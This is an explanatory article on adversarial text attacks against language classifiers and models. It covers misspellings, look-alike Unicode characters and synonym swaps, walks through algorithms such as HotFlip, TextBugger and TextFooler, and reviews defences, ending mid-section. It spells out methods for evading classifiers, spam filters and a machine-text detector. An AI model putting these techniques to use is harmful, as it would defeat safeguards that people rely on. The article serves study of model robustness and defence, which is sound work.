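# Adversarial misspellings, word swaps and rewritten phrases in language processing, and whether readers notice them

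## What is an adversarial example when text cannot be changed invisibly?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the model under attack is the target model. In natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language, the input is a text such as a review, an e-mail or a sentence for translation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these alterations as evasion attacks, meaning attacks on a model already in use, and traces early demonstrations to work on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013, in research on image recognition. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and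 colleagues (2019) credit Jia and Liang with the first attack on neural networks that process text, in 2017.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review that contains the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, was trained further on film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. It correctly labels this line negative. Adding an "s" to "film" changes the label to positive, though hardly any reader would take the altered line for praise.

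### From words to numbers

A text classifier is a program that scores a text for each label on a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative. Other flips are much narrower. In a review that Morris and colleagues print, changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" moves the output from 60.8% negative to 50.4% positive. Both count as successful attacks because only the label with the highest score matters.

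Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dictionary of whole words has no entry for a word absent from the training data, so many systems split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and some replace a string they cannot match with an "unknown" token. Changing one letter can therefore turn a familiar token into quite different ones.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers that represents it. Training produces these lists on the assumption that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Other programs compute one embedding for a whole sentence. The usual measure of how close two embeddings p and q lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

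cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Here ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For p = (3, 4) and q = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length 1, as is common, setting a minimum cosine is equivalent to setting a maximum straight-line distance, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(p, q). A minimum cosine of 0.9, for instance, allows a distance of up to about 0.45.

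Attack programs use a minimum similarity score to decide whether a replacement word, or a whole altered sentence, is close enough to the original. The score reflects how people use words, which is not quite the same as whether they would accept the swap, so someone still has to ask people where to set the minimum.

### Pixels and letters

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can add a little to each of them. If x is the original image and η the perturbation, the altered image is x + η, and the attacker keeps every entry of η between −ε and ε for some small ε. One standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, sets

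η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. With ε small enough, people see the same picture. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) states the contrast plainly: in images a fixed distance between pixel values can define "imperceptible", while for language *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds "no obvious choice".

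Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "film" and "films". An attacker can shift a word's embedding by a small η, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the result may not match any word. Changing the visible text requires replacing, adding or removing a symbol, and Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, call every such change "unavoidably perceptible". A small edit can also reverse the meaning. Deleting "not" from a review may turn a complaint into a compliment, whereas changing single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. An attacker working with text therefore has to hide the change and preserve the correct answer separately, while in images a small ε achieves both.

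There is one exception, because text that looks the same on a screen can be stored as different codes. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues inserted invisible characters and swapped letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic х for the Latin x. When they replaced one Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike, Google Translate at the time returned the Russian word for "father". The trick also works outside the laboratory. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), text messages with invisible characters and look-alike letters reached phones intact and looked identical on Android and iOS. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that a milder version, which uses letters that are only similar in shape, affects human readers only mildly or not at all. Readers can see the altered words when the attack uses ordinary misspellings,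 word swaps or rewritten phrases.

### A model, a goal and a list of constraints

Since invisibility is not available, Morris and colleagues define a successful attack by a list of conditions. Let F be the model, which maps each text to an output, and let x be a text for which F gives the correct output. The attacker looks for an altered text x_adv that passes two kinds of test, each with a yes-or-no result:

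- a goal function G(F, x_adv), which is true if the attack has achieved its aim;
- constraints C₁, …, Cₙ, each of which compares x with x_adv and is true if the alteration is acceptable.

The attack succeeds if G and all the constraints are true. In the film review, F(x) is "negative" and the attack is untargeted, so G is true if F(x_adv) is any other label. A targeted attack requires one particular wrong label, which is equivalent when there are only two labels. Attacks on translation systems may have other goals, such as changing every word of the translation or inserting a chosen keyword.

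The constraints matter most, because without them an attacker could meet the goal by replacing the review with a glowing one. They are meant to ensure that the correct label has not changed, but they do this indirectly, by comparing two texts. A text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label too. Morris and colleagues describe an exception: if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. A text can also keep its label when its meaning changes. A glowing review of a film set in Paris is still glowing if "Paris" becomes "London". Label preservation, where readers still give the text its original correct label, is therefore usually a weaker condition than meaning preservation, where readers agree that both versions say the same thing.

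Automatic constraints can fail as well. If a similarity model wrongly scores an altered sentence as equivalent to the original, the attack program records a success, which is counted as the classifier's failure rather than the similarity model's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses the term "second-order adversarial examples" for texts that fool the model checking the constraint.

To run an attack, a program needs two more parts, which the software library *TextAttack* treats as separate modules. A transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms for each word, and a search method selects which of them to try. The program discards candidates that break a constraint, submits the rest to the model, keeps the most promising and repeats until it meets the goal or runs out of candidates. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible replacements for each has 11²⁰ versions, about 7 × 10²⁰,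 which is too many to try, so search methods take shortcuts, such as starting with the words that influence the output most.

### Four families of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four families and illustrate them with the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet XVIII, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Each altered line below breaks one of the four.

| Constraint | Altered line | What is wrong |
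|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The comparison has changed |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb does not fit "I" |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" next to "thee" suggests tampering |

Overlap is the easiest to compute. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The distance from "film" to "films" is 1, and from "summer" to "winter" it is 4. This distance is a poor guide to meaning. Most readers can still decipher "5umm3r's", while "winter's" is spelled correctly but ruins the comparison. Non-suspicion is the hardest to define because it depends on the setting. A sentence that seems normal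 in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checking program needs correct grammar, but someone distributing illegal copies of a PDF can ignore non-suspicion, because the people who download the file know it has been altered and do not mind. How often real attackers need to escape notice is disputed.

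### What attackers change and what they know

Attackers change text at three levels. At the character level, they insert, delete, swap or replace letters, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes one program, TextBugger, that also splits words with a space. At the word level, they replace one word with another, such as "perfect" with "spotless", or add and remove single words. At the level of phrases and sentences, they rewrite a passage or add new text to it.

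The level at which an attack edits text affects which constraints it can meet. In the classification by Morris and colleagues, character edits sacrifice grammar, because a misspelling is a deliberate error, and rely on readers to correct it mentally. Full paraphrases sacrifice overlap, because a rewritten sentence may share few characters with its source. Synonym swaps are meant to satisfy all four families of constraints, but when Morris and colleagues tested two such attacks, many of the altered texts did not.

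Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients to calculate which change should do the most damage. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. If those include scores, the attacker can replace a word, note how far the score for the correct label drops, and build on the changes that lower it. If the model returns only labels, the search is harder because most changes leave the label the same. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting texts on the real target. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It considers white-box attacks mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

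### Counting successes

The two usual measures of an attack's effect are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts that the attack alters in a way that makes the model err. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the model still labels correctly after every successful alteration is made.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. The attack targets only those 90, since the other ten are already misclassified, and it finds an alteration that meets the constraints for 72 of them. The attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The classifier still labels 18 reviews correctly, so accuracy under attack is 18/100, or 18%. In general, accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.9 × 0.2. Dividing 72 by all 100 reviews would instead give a success rate of 72% for the same attack.

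*TextAttack* includes results for a small, older type of sentiment classifier trained on 3,000 examples. Its accuracy was 77.30% on unchanged text, 59.01% under one misspelling attack and 2.23% under TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. The attacks' success rates were therefore about 24% and 97%.

Neither calculation involves human readers. If people read the 72 altered reviews and found that 12 now expressed the opposite opinion, the classifier would have been right about those 12, and the share of genuine errors would fall from 80% (72/90) to about 67% (60/90).

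### Misreading, suspecting and locating

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used separate questions to study the different ways readers may react to an altered text. Participants first labelled a text positive or negative, then said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they selected the words they thought it had changed.

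Whether a rewording changes a review's verdict is separate from whether readers notice it. In one review that Morris and colleagues print, "hardly" becomes "just" in the phrase "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The new wording is only slightly odd, but a reader may well take it as kinder than the original, in which case the label has changed for people too. In "clever smithereens", the verdict on the film is still clear, but the strange word draws attention. "Skip the films" probably neither changes the verdict nor stands out.

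The suspicion rate is the share of texts that readers judge to have been altered by a computer. It should be compared with the rate for untouched texts, because people also make typing errors and write clumsy sentences. The location rate is the share of altered words that readers correctly point out. If a reader marks three of a text's four altered words, the rate is 75%, no matter how many unaltered words the reader also marks. A reader who marked every word would therefore score 100%. To address this, Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran a version in which participants were told how many words had changed and had to select exactly that number.

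## How can a few misspellings break a model?

A misspelling first causes trouble in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of whole words and fragments. It starts at the left end of a word, takes the longest entry that fits, and repeats the search on what remains. Suppose the vocabulary contains "graced" and a writer drops the "r". The tokenizer tries "gaced", "gace" and "gac" before it finds "ga", then finds "ced" among the fragments that can continue a word. The model now receives two tokens instead of one. Training shaped the embedding of "graced" on sentences containing that word, but it shaped those of "ga" and "ced" on unrelated words that contained them. Later layers of the network may or may not recover the original word.

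A classifier with a dictionary of whole words loses more information. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example "this film has a special place in my heart", with "heart" misspelled as "herat". If "herat" is not in the dictionary, it is replaced by the same "unknown" token as every other missing word, so the classifier has no information about which word was there. Gao and colleagues argue that a misspelling will rarely produce another real word, because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. This underestimates the chance for short words, since many real words have similar spellings. Dropping a letter from "ships" gives "hips", and even "herat" matches the name of a city in Afghanistan.

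Their experiments fit this account. Substituting, deleting or inserting a letter did about the same damage, as you would expect if every misspelling ends up as the same token. Varying the dictionary's size from 5,000 to 20,000 words made very little difference.

Models that take in single characters have no unknown words, but misspellings can still mislead them. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) examined how such a model represented misspelled words. When "talk" was changed to "taln", the closest words were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". When "local" was changed to "loral", they were "moral" and "coral". The original word was not among the closest in either case, because the model built its representation from the letters, and the changed letter made that representation more similar to those of other words.

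A misspelling changes both the letters and the way the tokenizer splits them. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the second effect by changing only the split, for instance feeding a model "prob" and "able" instead of the single token "probable". They followed OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, through its training and measured how far an unusual split moved its internal representation of a prompt. The shift shrank in most layers but never vanished, and it grew in the last layer. Typos produced a similar pattern. The model could still solve programming and arithmetic problems from oddly split prompts, and it occasionally solved one that it had missed with the normal split. An unfamiliar split alone therefore does not make a word unreadable to a recent model, but with a typo the model must also infer the intended word.

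### Calculating which letter to change

An attacker with access to the model's gradients can estimate the effect of every possible one-letter change at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this idea to develop HotFlip, an attack on character-level classifiers.

Such a classifier represents each character as a row of numbers, one for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol that is present and a 0 for all the others. Replacing character a with character b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss J for each entry, so the estimated change in the loss is

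ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Suppose an alphabet has only three letters, a, b and c, and the slopes for them at a position where the text has an "a" are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4. Changing the "a" to "b" should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and changing it to "c" should lower the loss by 0.6. The attacker picks "b", unless a change at another position should raise the loss more.

Running the model once and computing one gradient gives this estimate for all positions and all letters. Finding the best single change by testing each one separately would take 250 × 69 = 17,250 runs for a text of 250 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

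The estimate is only first-order, meaning it extends the slope at the current text in a straight line, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one letter for another. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change and keeps the ten most promising partial solutions instead of committing to one. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how rough the estimate can be when an attacker swaps whole tokens. They altered up to 30% of the tokens in passages given to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its average prediction error per token. The error was 8.52 with random replacements and only slightly higher, 8.91, with the replacement that the gradient ranked first. It rose to 11.03 when the program tried the 50 top-ranked replacements and kept the most damaging, so the gradient was more useful for shortlisting replacements than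 for choosing one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The attack could change at most 10% of a story's characters, and it could not turn one word in the vocabulary into another. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when the classifier had to be 90% confident in the wrong topic for the attack to count as a success. When the required confidence was 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about ten in a 250-character story.

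Changing one letter was sometimes enough to change the classifier's label. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto moved the output from 57% World to 95% Science/Technology. The classifier's confidence was already low for that story, but in another, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the output from 75% World to 94% Business. People coped much better with altered text. When crowd workers sorted 600 stories, half of them altered, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean ones and 85.71% on the altered ones.

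### Ranking the words from outside

A black-box attacker can find the words that matter most by removing or masking each one in turn and measuring how the model's score changes. DeepWordBug, a program by Gao and colleagues, does this in several ways. The simplest replaces a word with the "unknown" token and records how far the score for the current label drops. If a classifier rates "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" 0.95 positive, and 0.55 after "favorite" is replaced, then "favorite" gets an importance score of 0.40.

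Two other methods suit recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes text in order. One compares the model's scores for the text up to a word, with and without that word, for example "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The other does the same for the text from that word onward, comparing "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The program then misspells the highest-ranked words until it reaches a fixed number of edits. It never tests which misspelling of a word works best, and there is little reason to do so for a word-level model, because nearly all misspellings become the unknown token.

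*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tests misspellings with a program that first submits each sentence of a document to the model separately. It drops the sentences that the model labels differently from the whole document and ranks the rest by the model's score. Within each sentence, it ranks words by how much deleting each one changes that score. It then generates five candidates for each important word: one with a space inserted, one with a letter missing, one with two letters swapped, one with a character replaced by a look-alike or a neighbouring key, and one that is a different word with a similar meaning. The program keeps the candidate that lowers the model's score most, and stops if an automatic similarity score for the whole text falls below 0.8. Because one of the five candidates is a word swap, the results do not measure the effect of misspellings alone.

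Both groups compared their word ranking with choosing words at random. Gao and colleagues' figures are average losses of accuracy across eight datasets, as a share of the original accuracy. Li and colleagues' figures are attack success rates on film reviews.

| Test | Random words | Ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, word-level network | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, character-level network | 11.0% | 48.6% |
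| Li and colleagues, logistic regression | 2.7% | 95.2% |
| Li and colleagues, recurrent network | 0.8% | 86.7% |

In the film-review tests, the random baseline altered 10% of the words, more than TextBugger needed. Against logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, TextBugger altered 4.9%, or about ten words in an average-length review. It used the model's gradients to rank the words in these tests. The damage therefore depended much more on which words the attacker misspelled than on how many.

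DeepWordBug's averages need careful interpretation because the program could make up to 30 edits in a text of any length. That is about 16% of the words in an e-mail from the spam-filter dataset, but nearly three-quarters of the words in an average news story from the tests, which had only 41. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objects that this much misspelling may change the meaning irreversibly. In the e-mail test, which is closer to "a few misspellings", the word-level network lost almost 30% of its accuracy when the edits were random and 73% when the best ranking method chose the words. Choosing the words still mattered, but less than the averages suggest.

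Li and colleagues also attacked commercial services, where they could see only the scores. On long film reviews, TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment tools, and 70.1% of the time against Google's. Against Amazon's tool, it changed 1.2% of the words, or two or three per review. The companies replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these results apply to the services as they were in 2018.

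Words that matter to one classifier tend to matter to others, so misspellings prepared on a substitute model can also work against a different one. Gao and colleagues took misspelled texts made for one network and fed them to others trained on the same task, some with different embeddings. The other networks' accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

### Typos that nobody chose

Ordinary typing errors fall on important and unimportant words alike, and a long review gives a classifier plenty of other evidence. Translation is more vulnerable because every word affects the output. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, showed that character-level translation systems were highly sensitive to random errors. They altered the words throughout a sentence, using both artificial noise, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and misspellings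 that people had really made. This changes far more of the text than HotFlip does, but it requires no knowledge of the model.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) measures the effect of misspellings with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. A system translating from German to English scored 12.49 on text with as many real misspellings as the test allowed. Adding random letter errors to its training text raised the score to 23.34, recovering about half of the loss caused by the misspellings. This suggests a score in the mid-thirties on clean text. For Czech, the training recovered only 20% of the loss. It made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of messy Reddit comments, perhaps because slang and missing punctuation are a different problem from wrong letters.

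Current models are much better at reading typos, but typos still affect them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. Their program imitates typing mistakes by hitting neighbouring keys on each language's keyboard and by swapping two letters only if different hands would type them. It puts more errors in longer words, and it leaves numbers intact so that a typo cannot change the right answer to a sum. The researchers added typos equal to 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words.

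The damage depended on the task. At 10%, the Qwen models, at least, got barely worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores fell from just over 50 points to about 45 on a reading test, and from about 40 to 27 on school mathematics problems at the highest rate. A model that has to reason through several steps has more chances to build on a misread word.

The kind of typo mattered as well. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, the same mathematics problems with three sorts of error. Its scores were:

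| Source of the errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, ignoring the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Corrections in Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| Imitated typing | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

At 70%, the model scored three times as high with realistic typos as with random letters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training text already contained similar typos. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain the low score in that row. Tests that insert random letters will exaggerate how much ordinary users' typos lower a model's score.

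Model size did not consistently protect against typos. With 10% typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, with a loss of 8.2% in the middle of the size range. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text. Additional training to follow instructions had much the same effect, and the Gemma models with that training still fell from around 48 to 33 points on the mathematics problems with 40% typos. English text suffered least. With 10% typos, the Gemma models did very slightly better in English than they did without typos, but they lost 11.9% in Russian.

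The researchers also tested three Qwen3 models on much harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, most clearly in Bengali and Russian. But each language had only 60 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. The 18 models in the main study have at most about 13 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how the largest commercial systems of 2026 respond to typos.

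Zhao and colleagues also did not choose their typos to do harm. Chan and colleagues directly compared chosen changes with random ones, using whole tokens instead of letters. They picked random positions in 300 passages from Wikipedia. Their attack replaced the tokens there with ones chosen using gradients, while a control version put random tokens in the same positions. They then let the model continue the text and measured how much of the continuation had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. With up to 5% of tokens altered, GPT-2 scored 0.25 for chosen tokens and 0.18 for random ones. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.24 and 0.18. Chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested, but the gap is far smaller than in the results of DeepWordBug and TextBugger. One likely reason is that the attack could not choose which positions to change, whereas the older programs got most of their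 effect from finding the right words.

The same researchers compared GPT-2's internal states on clean and altered passages, layer by layer. Keyboard typos and random characters moved those states further from the originals than swapping tokens or shuffling their order did. Two things inflate the difference. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens, so every later token is compared with the wrong token in the clean text. A given error rate also alters more words when it applies to letters than when it applies to tokens. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵).

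### Letters that only look right

Boucher and colleagues exploit the same weakness with look-alike letters and invisible characters. A Cyrillic "а" in an English word stops the tokenizer from finding the word, so it uses rare fragments or the unknown token instead. An invisible character inside the word can have the same effect.

Lookalike and invisible characters are easier to undo than misspellings. A program has to guess whether "herat" was meant to be "heart", but a Cyrillic "а" between Latin letters has an obvious Latin equivalent, which the program can look up in a table prepared in advance. It can also delete invisible characters. Engineers call this clean-up normalisation, and how well it works depends on the kind they use.

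Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested look-alike characters on a program that detects machine-written text. The detector, based on BERT's successor RoBERTa, caught all the machine-written samples before the attack. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more did not raise that share. Applying NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalisation, left the escape rate at 41%. NFKC merges different codes for the same character, such as a full-width "ａ" and an ordinary one, but it treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as distinct. A lookup table that mapped look-alikes to Latin letters cut the escape rate to 2%.

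The test covered one detector and only English text. The detector also wrongly labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-made. The contrast between the two clean-up methods does not depend on the detector's quality, because neither method changes the detector. A system that also handles Russian would need a more careful rule, such as converting a letter only when its neighbours come from the other alphabet.

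### Repairing the text or hardening the model

No such table exists for ordinary misspellings. Defenders have mainly tried training the model on misspelled text or correcting the text before the model receives it.

Training on random errors protects a model against random errors, as the translation results show, and it changed BLEU on other text by less than one point in either direction. It helps much less against an attacker who chooses which letters to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on random letter changes and then attacked it with HotFlip, which still succeeded on 95.63% of the stories, compared with 98.16% without the extra training. Errors on clean stories rose slightly, from 8.27% to 8.60%. After training on changes chosen by HotFlip itself, the attack still succeeded on 69.32% of the stories, and errors on clean stories fell to 7.65%. The version of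 HotFlip used in training had to be fast, so it made all its changes after a single gradient computation, while the real attack searched more thoroughly.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a separate network, a word recogniser, to recover the intended words from misspelled ones before the text reached the classifier. A BERT model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when an attacker could change one well-chosen character per review. The word recogniser raised accuracy under attack to 75%, still about 15 points below the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews. It worked better than ordinary spell checkers or training on misspelled text.

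A corrector of this kind is itself a model, so an attacker can look for misspellings that it gets wrong. It can also change words that were already correct. If it always turns "herat" into "heart", it will introduce errors into news reports about Herat, a city in Afghanistan. It may do the same to other names, slang and technical terms.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that typos could turn into one another and gives the classifier only a code for the group, instead of trying to recover the exact word. If every permitted misspelling of a word leads to the same code, none of them can change the output, so the defence also holds against attacks not yet devised. Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes had an average accuracy of 71.3% against every typo in the family considered. BERT with a typo corrector had 35.3% against a simple search for bad typos.

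The guarantee covers only that family of typos, and it makes the classifier less accurate on clean text. Swapping the middle letters of "form" gives "from", so a code that ignores such swaps has to treat the two words as one, even when the writer spelled both correctly. Grouping more words under one code protects against more typos but erases more distinctions between words. Jones and colleagues therefore had to balance the codes' stability under misspelling against how much of the original sentence they preserved.

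## How does replacing words with near-synonyms change a model's answer?

Two words with nearly the same meaning can have quite different effects on a classifier's score. If "dull" appeared in hundreds of negative reviews during training and "drab" in only a few, "dull" will probably count more toward a negative rating. An attacker could therefore replace "dull" with "drab" to make a review score as less negative, and a spell checker wouldn't flag the change because both words are spelled correctly.

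*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the word-swapping program that researchers usually compare later attacks against. It is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores.

### TextFooler step by step

Like TextBugger, TextFooler first measures how much each word matters by deleting it. Let X be the text, Y its correct label, X∖w the text without the word w, and F_Y the model's score for Y. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is

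I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the program also adds the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two labels, the scores add up to 1, so the two brackets are equal and the importance doubles. The program sorts the words by importance and drops stop words (common function words such as "the" and "when").

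TextFooler then goes through the list in order, collecting for each word up to 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It uses "counter-fitted" embeddings. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, adjusts existing embeddings to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. Ordinary embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words appear in similar sentences.

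The first filter removes candidates with a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the text, uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compute embeddings of the old and new texts, and rejects the candidate if the similarity between the embeddings is not above a minimum ε. Jin and colleagues give no value for ε.

The program submits the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the label, the program outputs the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's score and goes on to the next word. This is a greedy search, because the program takes the best step each time and never revises earlier replacements.

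Take the review "A dull film with a clumsy plot", with invented scores. The model rates it 0.92 negative and 0.08 positive.

| Deleted word | Negative score afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.45 (label changes) | 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 |
| clumsy | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| plot | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "dull". Suppose the neighbours are "dullness", "blunt", "boring" and "drab". The first filter removes "dullness" because it is a noun, and "blunt" fails the sentence check. "Boring" raises the negative score to 0.94 and "drab" lowers it to 0.63. Neither changes the label, so the program keeps "drab" and moves on to "clumsy". "Awkward" lowers the score to 0.55, "graceless" to 0.47 and "gawky" to 0.38. The last two change the label to positive. "Gawky" lowers the score more, but if "graceless" leaves the sentence closer to the original, the program picks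 "graceless" and outputs "A drab film with a graceless plot". The attack has changed two of seven words and queried the model 13 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions and five times for the candidates.

### The published program and its copies

Many later researchers ran TextFooler through the TextAttack library, whose version differs from the published description. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the program that Jin and colleagues released required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between a word and its replacement, not the published 0.7, so it accepted less similar words. TextAttack copies the lower value and also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

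The sentence check uses angular similarity, which is normally 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two embeddings in radians. The released code left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, so θ could be at most 0.5. TextAttack restores the division and sets the minimum to 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, which permits the same angles and corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. It computes the similarity over a window of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts, including our seven-word review. It also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up. The pseudocode by Jin and colleagues does the same, although their prose describes a comparison with the original.

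The filters let through some strange replacements. In one example from Jin and colleagues, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The two verbs are close in one sense of "show", but an embedding represents all of a word's senses with a single list of numbers. The results are worse without the sentence check. With it, the attack changed "very expressive" faces to "very affective" ones, and without it, to "very diction". The check weakens the attack only a little, though. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the check and 6.2% without it.

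TextFooler greatly reduced the accuracy of the models of its time. The figures below are for BERT, trained further on each task. In the last task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
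| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Inference between sentences | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

Much of the drop in accuracy came from ranking the words to choose which ones to replace, as it did with misspellings. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on short film reviews and 80.8% on news. In the fake-news test, TextFooler easily made the model label real articles as fake, but making it label fake articles as real was much harder.

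### Ranking words by what can replace them

Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but the attacker cannot use that if the word has no suitable synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore tried out the replacements before deciding on an order. Their program, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database that groups English words by meaning. For each word i it finds the synonym that lowers the score for the correct label most, and records that drop as ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ with DeepWordBug's simplest test, which puts the "unknown" token in the word's place. The score that sets the order is

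Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

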